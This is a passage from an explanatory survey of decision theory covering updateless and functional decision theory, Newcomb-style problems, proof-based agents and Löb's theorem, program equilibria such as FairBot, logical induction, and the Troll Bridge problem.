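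Dai's original design chooses the output for one input at a time, which can go wrong when copies of the agent receive different inputs. Suppose two copies, labelled 1 and 2, must each pick A or B, and each wins $10 if their picks differ. Neither copy can tell which letter is better without knowing what it would have picked under the other label. In 2010 Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a *policy*, a plan that assigns an act to every observation it might make. The policy "A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2" wins $10 for each copy.

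McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as a formula. The agent computes, for every policy f,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements policy f. Before taking any input into account, the agent finds the policy with the highest total. When it receives an observation X, it takes the action that policy assigns to X.

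FDT, as defined by the formula above, picks an act for the observation the agent has actually made. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that picks a whole policy, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

### Counterfactual mugging

According to Timelines Wiki, the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example of updateless reasoning in March 2009, five months before Dai's post on UDT. In Nesov's (2009) *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest predictor called Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent knew none of this before the toss, and it will never meet Omega again.

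The coin has already landed, so paying gains the agent nothing. CDT and EDT agents compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuse. A UDT agent compares two policies using the probabilities it had before the toss:

Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950

Refuse if asked: $0

An updateless agent pays when the coin lands tails. An FDT agent also pays, because its function's output on tails is what Omega would have predicted on heads, and it doesn't condition on having seen tails. According to LessWrong's wiki, CDT and EDT agents would see the value of agreeing to pay before the coin flip, but they refuse once it lands tails.

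Omega doesn't have to be a very good predictor. In Dai's version of the problem, the agent pays if returning "give $100" makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. An increase of more than one percentage point is enough here, because the prize is a hundred times the price.

Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit really counts as "winning", and did not claim that the calculation settles the matter. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say yes if they think of Omega as a part of the environment that often makes such offers.

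One of Nesov's readers objected that there could just as easily be a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. Defenders replied that someone who has actually met Omega has little reason to expect No-mega as well. But a UDT agent is supposed to decide by how likely it thought each being was before the meeting.

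### Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver offers to take the hitchhiker to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it keeps the money. An EDT agent does the same, because it already knows that it is safe, and paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there.

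An FDT agent in the city considers what its function returns on the input "in the city". The driver's judgement in the desert depended on that output. If the output is "pay", the agent gets a lift 99% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. If the output is "refuse", the driver leaves it behind 99% of the time, and the expected loss is $990,000. Unlike the other two, the agent pays, because it doesn't condition on having arrived before it compares the options.

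Transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box behind on seeing the second box full. The agent sees that the second box is full. CDT and EDT agents then choose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, so they take both boxes.

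The FDT agent intervenes on its function's output for the input "full". If the output is "one box", the predictor fills the box 99% of the time and the agent takes the million. The other 1% of the time, the agent finds the box empty and takes the $1,000, so the expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", the box is full only 1% of the time, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. The FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind. Although it can see that the box is full, it evaluates taking both boxes by imagining a situation in which the box is probably empty.

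Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes here, though many people also think the hitchhiker should pay. They suggest that the difference comes from how the stories are told. The money is in plain view in the box story, while the hitchhiker story makes readers picture dying in the desert, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

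An FDT agent's policy can lead to a bad outcome when the predictor makes a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of the virus blackmail from the previous section in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and can do $1,000,000 of damage. An agent that always pays loses $1,000 every time. An agent that never pays gets the demand only when the blackmailer has wrongly predicted that it would pay. If that happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays. Bomb, the critics' best-known case against FDT, has the same structure, but the agent loses its life instead of money.

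### Death in Damascus

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) uses a version of the Death in Damascus case against CDT. The agent is in Damascus, values its life at $1,000, and can flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1. Death has already predicted, without error, where the agent will be. A CDT agent's preferred city keeps changing as it revises its beliefs about where it will go.

Suppose a CDT agent starts out 90% confident that it will stay. It then values staying at 0.1 × 1,000 = $100 and fleeing at 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = $899. But its preference for fleeing is evidence that it will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that the agent should keep revising its credences until the two acts look equally good. This happens when it is 50.05% confident that it will stay, and it may then do either. If it decides by a mental coin toss with these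 odds, and Death can predict the toss, it always dies, and just under half the time it also pays a dollar to flee to Aleppo.

For an FDT agent, Death's location changes with the function's output. The agent dies whether it flees or stays, and fleeing also costs a dollar, so it stays. An EDT agent also stays, because either act is conclusive evidence of where Death is.

The CDT agent loses at most a dollar here, but the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a variant in which it could lose much more. Fleeing is now free, but the agent can also pay $1 for a truly random coin, whose toss Death can't predict, and let it decide where to go. The agent will certainly die if it refuses the coin and has a 50% chance of surviving if it buys it. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so one of the two cities always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival for free. The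 agent values that city at $500 or more and the coin at $499, so it turns the coin down. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed defenders of CDT would do this. An FDT agent buys the coin, because it values the coin at $499 and either city at nothing.

They accept that other versions of CDT might have a way to recommend the coin, so they also describe a case in which the option they think best is causally dominated. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay to climb Mount Olympus. People who die on Olympus get to talk with the gods, which is worth $500 more than the climb costs. These are the payoffs:

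| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, climbing is worse than either of the other options, so no standard version of CDT permits it. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so only the outcomes on the diagonal can occur. Climbing is worth 500 there and the other two options are worth 0, so FDT and EDT agents both climb.

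### XOR blackmail

EDT and FDT agree about Death in Damascus and its variants, but they disagree about XOR blackmail ("XOR" stands for "exclusive or"). This is the Evidential Blackmail puzzle from the previous section, with termites instead of a financial scandal. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

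As in Evidential Blackmail, an EDT agent pays, because once the letter has come, paying proves that there are no termites. A CDT agent has some credence t that there are termites. Paying doesn't change t and costs $1,000, so the agent refuses.

An FDT agent also refuses, but for another reason. Its graph has an arrow from the function to the sending of the letter, but none from the function to the termites. If the function returns "pay", the letter comes only when there are no termites, and the expected loss is $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t). If it returns "refuse", the letter comes only when there are termites, and the expected loss is $1,000,000t. Refusing is therefore better by $1,000(1 − t). Levinstein and Soares also find that refusing is better, but by a slightly larger amount, a flat $1,000, because they count the payment even when no letter arrives.

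A CDT agent and an FDT agent who both refuse to pay would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent would say that the letter would still have come and the house would still have had termites, which means a perfect predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent would say that the letter would never have come.

### Two independent choices

FDT combines two departures from CDT, a different notion of dependence and a different way of handling observations. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event, such as the decision, the prediction and the payoff. A *mechanised* causal graph adds a second node for each event, which stands for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's *decision rule*, which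 determines how the agent would respond to anything it might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the graph includes these two paths:

decision rule → decision → payoff

decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

An EDT agent conditions on its decision, which is evidence about its rule and therefore about the prediction. A CDT agent intervenes on its decision, which removes the link from the rule to the decision. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule, which affects the payoff through both the decision and the prediction.

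The extra nodes also help make transparent Newcomb well defined. Suppose the predictor forecast whether the agent would take one box. An agent that took one box only when the million was missing would make every forecast wrong, so no such predictor could be accurate. In the graph, the decision and the prediction would depend on each other, forming a circle. The circle disappears if the prediction depends on the agent's rule, for example on what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

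MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. A theory is *evidential* if the agent conditions, *causal* if it intervenes in a model of physical causes, and *functional* if it intervenes in a model that also includes logical dependence. A theory is *updateful* if the agent evaluates its decision given what it has observed, and *updateless* if it evaluates its whole rule without conditioning on any observation. This gives six theories:

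| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on decision and observations | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | intervenes on decision, given observations; physical causes | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | intervenes on decision, given observations; logical causes | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
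| Updateless EDT | conditions on rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | intervenes on rule; physical causes | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | intervenes on rule; logical causes | one box | one box | cooperate |

The results in the transparent Newcomb column depend only on whether the theory is updateless. An updateless CDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind without any notion of logical dependence, because its rule is a physical cause of the prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent has nothing to observe before it chooses, so being updateless makes no difference. The result depends instead on what changes when the agent intervenes on its rule. Both prisoners run the same source code, which has compiled into the same rule for each. On the physical reading, the intervention changes the compiled rule in one prisoner only, so an updateless CDT agent defects. On the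 logical reading, it changes how the code compiles everywhere, so an FDT agent cooperates.

UDT is harder to classify. MacDermott and colleagues say that Dai intended it to be evidential and updateless, with the agent thinking of itself as an algorithm. But UDT seems to lead to different choices from updateless EDT in cases like the smoking lesion, so they prefer to group it with FDT. They add that neither UDT nor FDT has a formal definition complete enough for a proper comparison.

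### Where the graph comes from

The FDT formula works only if somebody supplies a graph showing what depends on the function's output. A CDT agent needs a graph too, but there are known methods for discovering causes. MacDermott and colleagues compare how each kind of agent would learn about a decision problem. An EDT agent could observe what similar agents did and how they fared. A CDT agent could run an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents, as long as no predictor could foresee the assignments. Nobody can yet describe a suitable experiment for an FDT agent, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

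Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to do without the graph. Their first formula uses an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical statement and returns the agent's credences about how things would be if the statement held. The operator would have to handle false statements, such as the denial of Fermat's last theorem, and they don't know how to define it. They also consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used a *different* function, which is at least possible. But the predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one, which raises the same difficulty.

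There is also no theory of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together. Exact copies are an easy case, but most predictors would have only a rough model of the agent. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs such a theory and leave it for later work.

A predictor can also be accurate without modelling the agent's reasoning. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Levinstein and Soares say that a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this should take both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. The agent therefore needs to know how the predictor works as well as how often it is right.

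The statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He adds a node for the decision theory that an agent follows, and asks which theory a policy-maker should impose on a whole population facing Newcomb's problem. The answer depends on how much more often the predictor would forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. With the usual sums of money, EDT does better if the difference is more than 0.1 percentage points. A predictor that goes by age, sex and education might be very accurate and still make the same forecasts whichever theory everyone followed.

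A story that gives a CDT agent everything it needs may still lack details needed to draw an FDT agent's graph. In Murder Lesion, one of Joyce's cases, the agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss. The lesion can't change what the agent's decision function returns for fixed inputs, because that is a matter of mathematics. So the graph can't include an arrow from the lesion to the function, though one may seem natural. The lesion must affect the act by some other route, which the story doesn't specify.

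Levinstein and Soares suppose that people sometimes shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends, and that the lesion affects which of the two they are prone to do. When the function determines what the agent does, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and the FDT agent shoots. They say that filling in the details differently would make it a different problem, possibly with a different answer.

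A similar choice arises with a button that kills all psychopaths, which the agent is confident only a psychopath would press. If being a psychopath is partly a matter of what one's decision function returns, pressing the button makes the agent a psychopath, so it refrains. If psychopathy affects behaviour by some route that bypasses the function, the case must be handled like Murder Lesion. The FDT formula doesn't determine which graph is right.

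UDT has the same gap. Dai's agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge what would follow from each output, but Dai left open how the subroutine would work.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT may adequately replace FDT. It needs only correlations between agents' rules and their results, which an observer can record. It also avoids EDT's mistake in XOR blackmail, because a policy of paying is no evidence about termites before the letter arrives. They think it differs from FDT only in cases that philosophers already suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion, so it is unclear how much an agent would lose by using updateless EDT instead of FDT.

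## Formal results about agents that reason about their own code

Newcomb's problem involves a single choice, whereas an artificial agent acts, observes the result and acts again. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out what CDT and EDT recommend for such an agent. The agent has a fixed lifetime and a model of its environment that assigns probabilities to both its observations and its own actions. The environment has a hidden state, which may include facts about the agent that the agent can't see, such as whether it is ill.

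### CDT and EDT over many steps

An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the hidden state. When it has many choices to make, it could count only its next action as evidence, or its whole plan for the rest of its life. Everitt and colleagues call these the action-evidential and policy-evidential versions of EDT. CDT has only one version, because considering the rest of the plan changes none of the probabilities. Intervening on a later action gives no information about the hidden state, and a later action can't cause an earlier observation.

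One example is similar to the smoking lesion problem, but with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected, and an untreated infection reduces its utility by 10. A doctor will cure the infection, but this reduces utility by 4. If the agent stays at home, it will meet a kitten with probability 1 if healthy and 0.2 if infected. Petting the kitten adds 1 to its utility. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy agents with probability 0.2.

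An EDT agent won't pet the kitten, because petting would be evidence of infection. So it compares seeing the doctor, worth −4, with staying at home and leaving any kitten alone. On the action-evidential version, an agent at home has a 40% chance of meeting no kitten, which would mean it is infected. If it meets a kitten and doesn't pet it, its chance of infection is only 1 in 21. Staying at home is therefore worth

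0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

and the agent goes to the doctor. A policy-evidential agent counts its plan not to pet kittens as evidence from the start. This lowers the chance of meeting no kitten from 40% to about 32%, which makes staying at home worth about −3.5, so the agent stays at home.

The figure of −3.5 depends on a quirk of the formal model. An agent that meets no kitten still makes a second move, which has no effect, and the model gives it a 50% chance of making the move its policy prescribes. Conditioning on the policy therefore halves the weight of the outcome with no kitten. Without the idle move, the same formula gives about −5.1, and both versions recommend the doctor. The two versions are different theories, but this example shows the difference only when the model includes the idle move.

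Neither version of EDT is updateless. In another example, the agent can look inside Newcomb's opaque box before it chooses. Both kinds of EDT agent decline to look. If they looked, they would take both boxes, as in transparent Newcomb, and they expect a higher payoff from taking one box without looking.

Everitt and colleagues think the test of an agent is whether it wins. By that standard, CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails in the parasite case. They add that neither theory, as they formalise it, can represent the logical link between the players when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own source code.

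### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways of reasoning about logical links, one with graphs, as in FDT, and one with proofs. In the proof-based approach, the agent is a program A, and its world is a program U that runs A somewhere inside it and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both and searches for proofs of sentences such as "if A returns this action, U returns that number". It then performs the action with the highest utility it has found. Nobody has to supply a graph. If the world contains an exact copy of A, the agent can prove that the copy returns whatever A returns.

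The agent searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so a sentence of PA can state what a program returns or that another sentence has a proof.

In Peano arithmetic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent won't take some action, every sentence of the form "if the agent takes this action, then Q" is true, even when Q is absurd. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof of such a sentence that leads the agent to reject a good action.

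Spurious proofs arise through a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that, for any sentence S, if PA can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", PA can also prove S. PA can therefore prove this conditional only for sentences it can also prove. If S is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

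In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility U is the number of dollars it takes. A follows a rule that looks safe. It searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A takes $5, U is x, and if A takes $10, U is y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let S be the sentence "if A takes $5, U is 5, and if A takes $10, U is 0".

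1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent's search then succeeds, so the agent takes the $5.
3. U is 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. The second half of S is also true, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the agent's code and elementary logic, so PA can prove the conclusion in step 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
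8. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Because the search has a length limit, the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The logic contains no mistake, and S is true. The online post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains that the agent's rule amounts to taking the $5 if it can prove that it will take the $5, and that such a proof is no reason to take it.

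Another post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that an agent built to look for one arbitrary sentence was never trying to maximise utility. The objection is fair for some versions of the problem, but the agent above will act on any proof that the $5 is better. An agent can also go wrong by relying on someone else's proof search. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof, checks that it is valid, and acts on it, so a malicious helper can mislead the agent with a spurious but valid proof.

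One repair is for the agent to find every statement of the form "If A takes this action, U is this value" that PA proves, then take the action with the highest utility. Taking that action makes the "if" clause true, so as long as PA proves only truths, the agent gets the utility it expected. "If A takes $10, U is 10" is easy to prove, so this agent takes the $10.

The other standard repair is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent immediately does anything it can prove it won't do. This breaks the argument at step 2. Even if S had a proof, the agent might already have proved that it wouldn't take the $10, and taken the $10 for that reason. This could happen only if PA were inconsistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule this case out. It therefore can't prove the conclusion in step 5, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

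### Programs that read each other's code

Proofs that make themselves true can also be useful. Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program.

CliqueBot is a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and this is an equilibrium because CliqueBot defects against every other program, so neither player gains by switching. But Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to end the cooperation.

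In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

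Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with their code. The proof works even if the two programs have different code. Let F be "the first program cooperates with the second" and G be "the second program cooperates with the first".

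1. If F has a proof, the second program finds it and cooperates, so G is true.
2. If G has a proof, the first program finds it and cooperates, so F is true.
3. A proof of "F and G" yields a proof of each. So if "F and G" has a proof, "F and G" is true.
4. PA can prove step 3 from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, "F and G" has a proof. Both programs find what they need, and both cooperate.

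The programs can be written in different languages and, in many cases, can use different formal systems. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues think this is a real fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could have made its host sicker but didn't, since nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

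PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. For the second proof, it needs a stronger system than Peano arithmetic (PA), one with an added axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and PA can't prove that this search fails without the added axiom.

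No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because the setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and computations that may be impossibly long.

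The theorems also don't settle the dispute between CDT and its rivals. FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares utilities. A CDT agent choosing which program to submit could choose FairBot without violating CDT, because the opponent's program will read the submission and react to it. A copy that runs the same program but has no access to the agent's code would not react in this way.

### Limited proofs and simulations

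A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Two FairBots that look only at proofs of up to k symbols still cooperate if k is large enough. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) lists how large k must be as an open problem. With an explicit figure, programmers would know how much computation this kind of cooperation requires.

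*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of limited searches in the proof-checking language Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues also settled an open question about what happens when the limited FairBot, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), meets CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

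"Cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels in the formal system, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, so by the same symmetry two CupodBots defect against each other.

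Other pairings remain unsolved. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails, and nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

Instead of trying to prove what its opponent will do, a program could simulate it. If both programs do this, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that this works even against a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove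 anything.

Oesterheld's method fails with three players because each simulated program simulates two others, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having the programs share a sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine its place in an imaginary repeated game and simulates the others only at earlier rounds. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could hold it to.

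Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't sustain every outcome that CliqueBot-style programs can. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14, though the others can hire a lawyer to enforce an equal split. If the programs can only randomise independently, a pirate who defects three-quarters of the time averages more than 10.6 pieces however the other two respond, because they can't reliably match their punishment to his defections.

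### A market in unproved statements

An agent that relies on proofs can't use a statement that is probably true but that it hasn't proved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known treatment of logical uncertainty. It describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the agent's credence in the statement, so a price of 50 cents means a credence of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one after another, while traders buy and sell according to fixed strategies.

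An agent whose probabilities are treated as market prices is a *logical inductor* if no trader using a polynomial-time (roughly, efficient) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If a contract paying $1 when a given digit of π is 7 kept selling for 30 cents, digit after digit, a trader could profit steadily by selling it. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents for digits that are too far along to compute in time.

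Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some algorithm meets this criterion and that the criterion implies many desirable properties. The prices become logically consistent in the limit. They come to reflect patterns among statements, often long before anyone could prove the statements one by one. The agent also learns its own current credences while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and comes to trust its future credences more than its present ones. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run.

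Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor is not a decision-making algorithm. One could build an agent that uses the inductor's prices to estimate the utility of each action, conditional on taking that action. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem then returns. An agent that always takes the $5 never observes what happens when it takes the $10. A trader who bets that the $10 would pay more can't collect, because the bet only counts if the agent takes the $10. The agent can therefore keep a false belief about the $10 forever and still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

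The usual fix is for the agent to occasionally explore by taking each action at random. Like the chicken rule, exploration prevents the agent from ever being certain that it won't take an action. The other obstacle the post describes is that nobody has worked out how an agent can be updateless about the result of a computation.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem tests all these repairs. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent must decide whether to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which here means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

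The agent finds every sentence it can prove of the form "if the agent takes action a, its utility is u" and takes the action with the highest utility, as in the first repair to the five-and-ten problem. If it can prove no such sentence, it stays put. Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose T has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing gives a better utility than −10.
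3. It has then proved two different utilities for something that it does, so its logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if T has a proof, T is true. PA can prove this, and by Löb's theorem T has a proof.

The agent concludes that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross. Demski objects to the reasoning, because the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across. He doesn't mind the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

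One reader of the post thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied with an analogy to chess. A player has to work out what follows from a move before judging whether it is crazy. Otherwise the player may reason in a circle, avoiding the move only because it looks crazy when it looks crazy only because the player would avoid it.

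The mistake is clearer in a version where the agent uses probabilities and the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it gives no weight to the possibility of a safe crossing. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001 and a safe crossing still had a utility of 10.

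Exploration doesn't help, because the troll can count a random crossing as a bad reason too. Demski says that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He omits the full derivation for this case. A later post, *passing troll bridge*, finds that failure is probable if credences jump to 100% as soon as the agent finds a proof. In the standard version of logical induction, a loophole appears to allow the same failure.

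A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning, can do better if it starts out fairly confident that crossing is good, because it then crosses and keeps crossing. Demski doesn't expect real systems to face this situation often. He uses the case to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and he calls it "the real smoking lesion". He thinks the proof-based agent makes EDT's mistake, because it treats its own action as an observation and then infers what else must be true.

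Demski calls this a catch-22, because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls, but agents that have it fail Troll Bridge. His follow-up, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, describes two ways to pass. The agent can be less strict about updating on proofs, though he would like a more principled reason for that. Or it can evaluate actions by some notion of what would happen if it took them, separate from what it can infer from the fact that it takes them. He calls any agent that does this a CDT agent, whether the notion is causal or logical. A logical version would face FDT's unsolved problem of how to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't.

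## The case for the standard theories in academic philosophy

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a replacement for CDT and EDT, which they say both give wrong answers. Most philosophers who defend one of those two theories don't think it gives wrong answers, so they see little need for a third. They mainly disagree with each other. Weirich (2015), reviewing Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the disagreement as a dispute over whether rational choice aims for good effects or for good news.

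### Why causalists take both boxes

One-boxers object that two-boxers end up poor. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". The predictor had left their opaque box empty, so they got the most they could, $1,000. Successful one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. Lewis follows Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding them in advance. Joyce adds that a two-boxer may sensibly wish she were the one-boxing type, because she can want a one-boxer's options without approving of a one-boxer's choice.

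Lewis doesn't think this refutes the one-boxers. By EDT's standard, an agent who expects a large enough reward to accompany one choice has a reason to make that choice, so she can't also expect the reward to go to people who choose irrationally. He calls the result a standoff.

Causalists also have an argument that doesn't depend on which agents end up richer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will advise taking both boxes. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice even if the friend doesn't exist. An EDT agent takes one box even though she knows that anyone who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted her to do well would tell her to take both.

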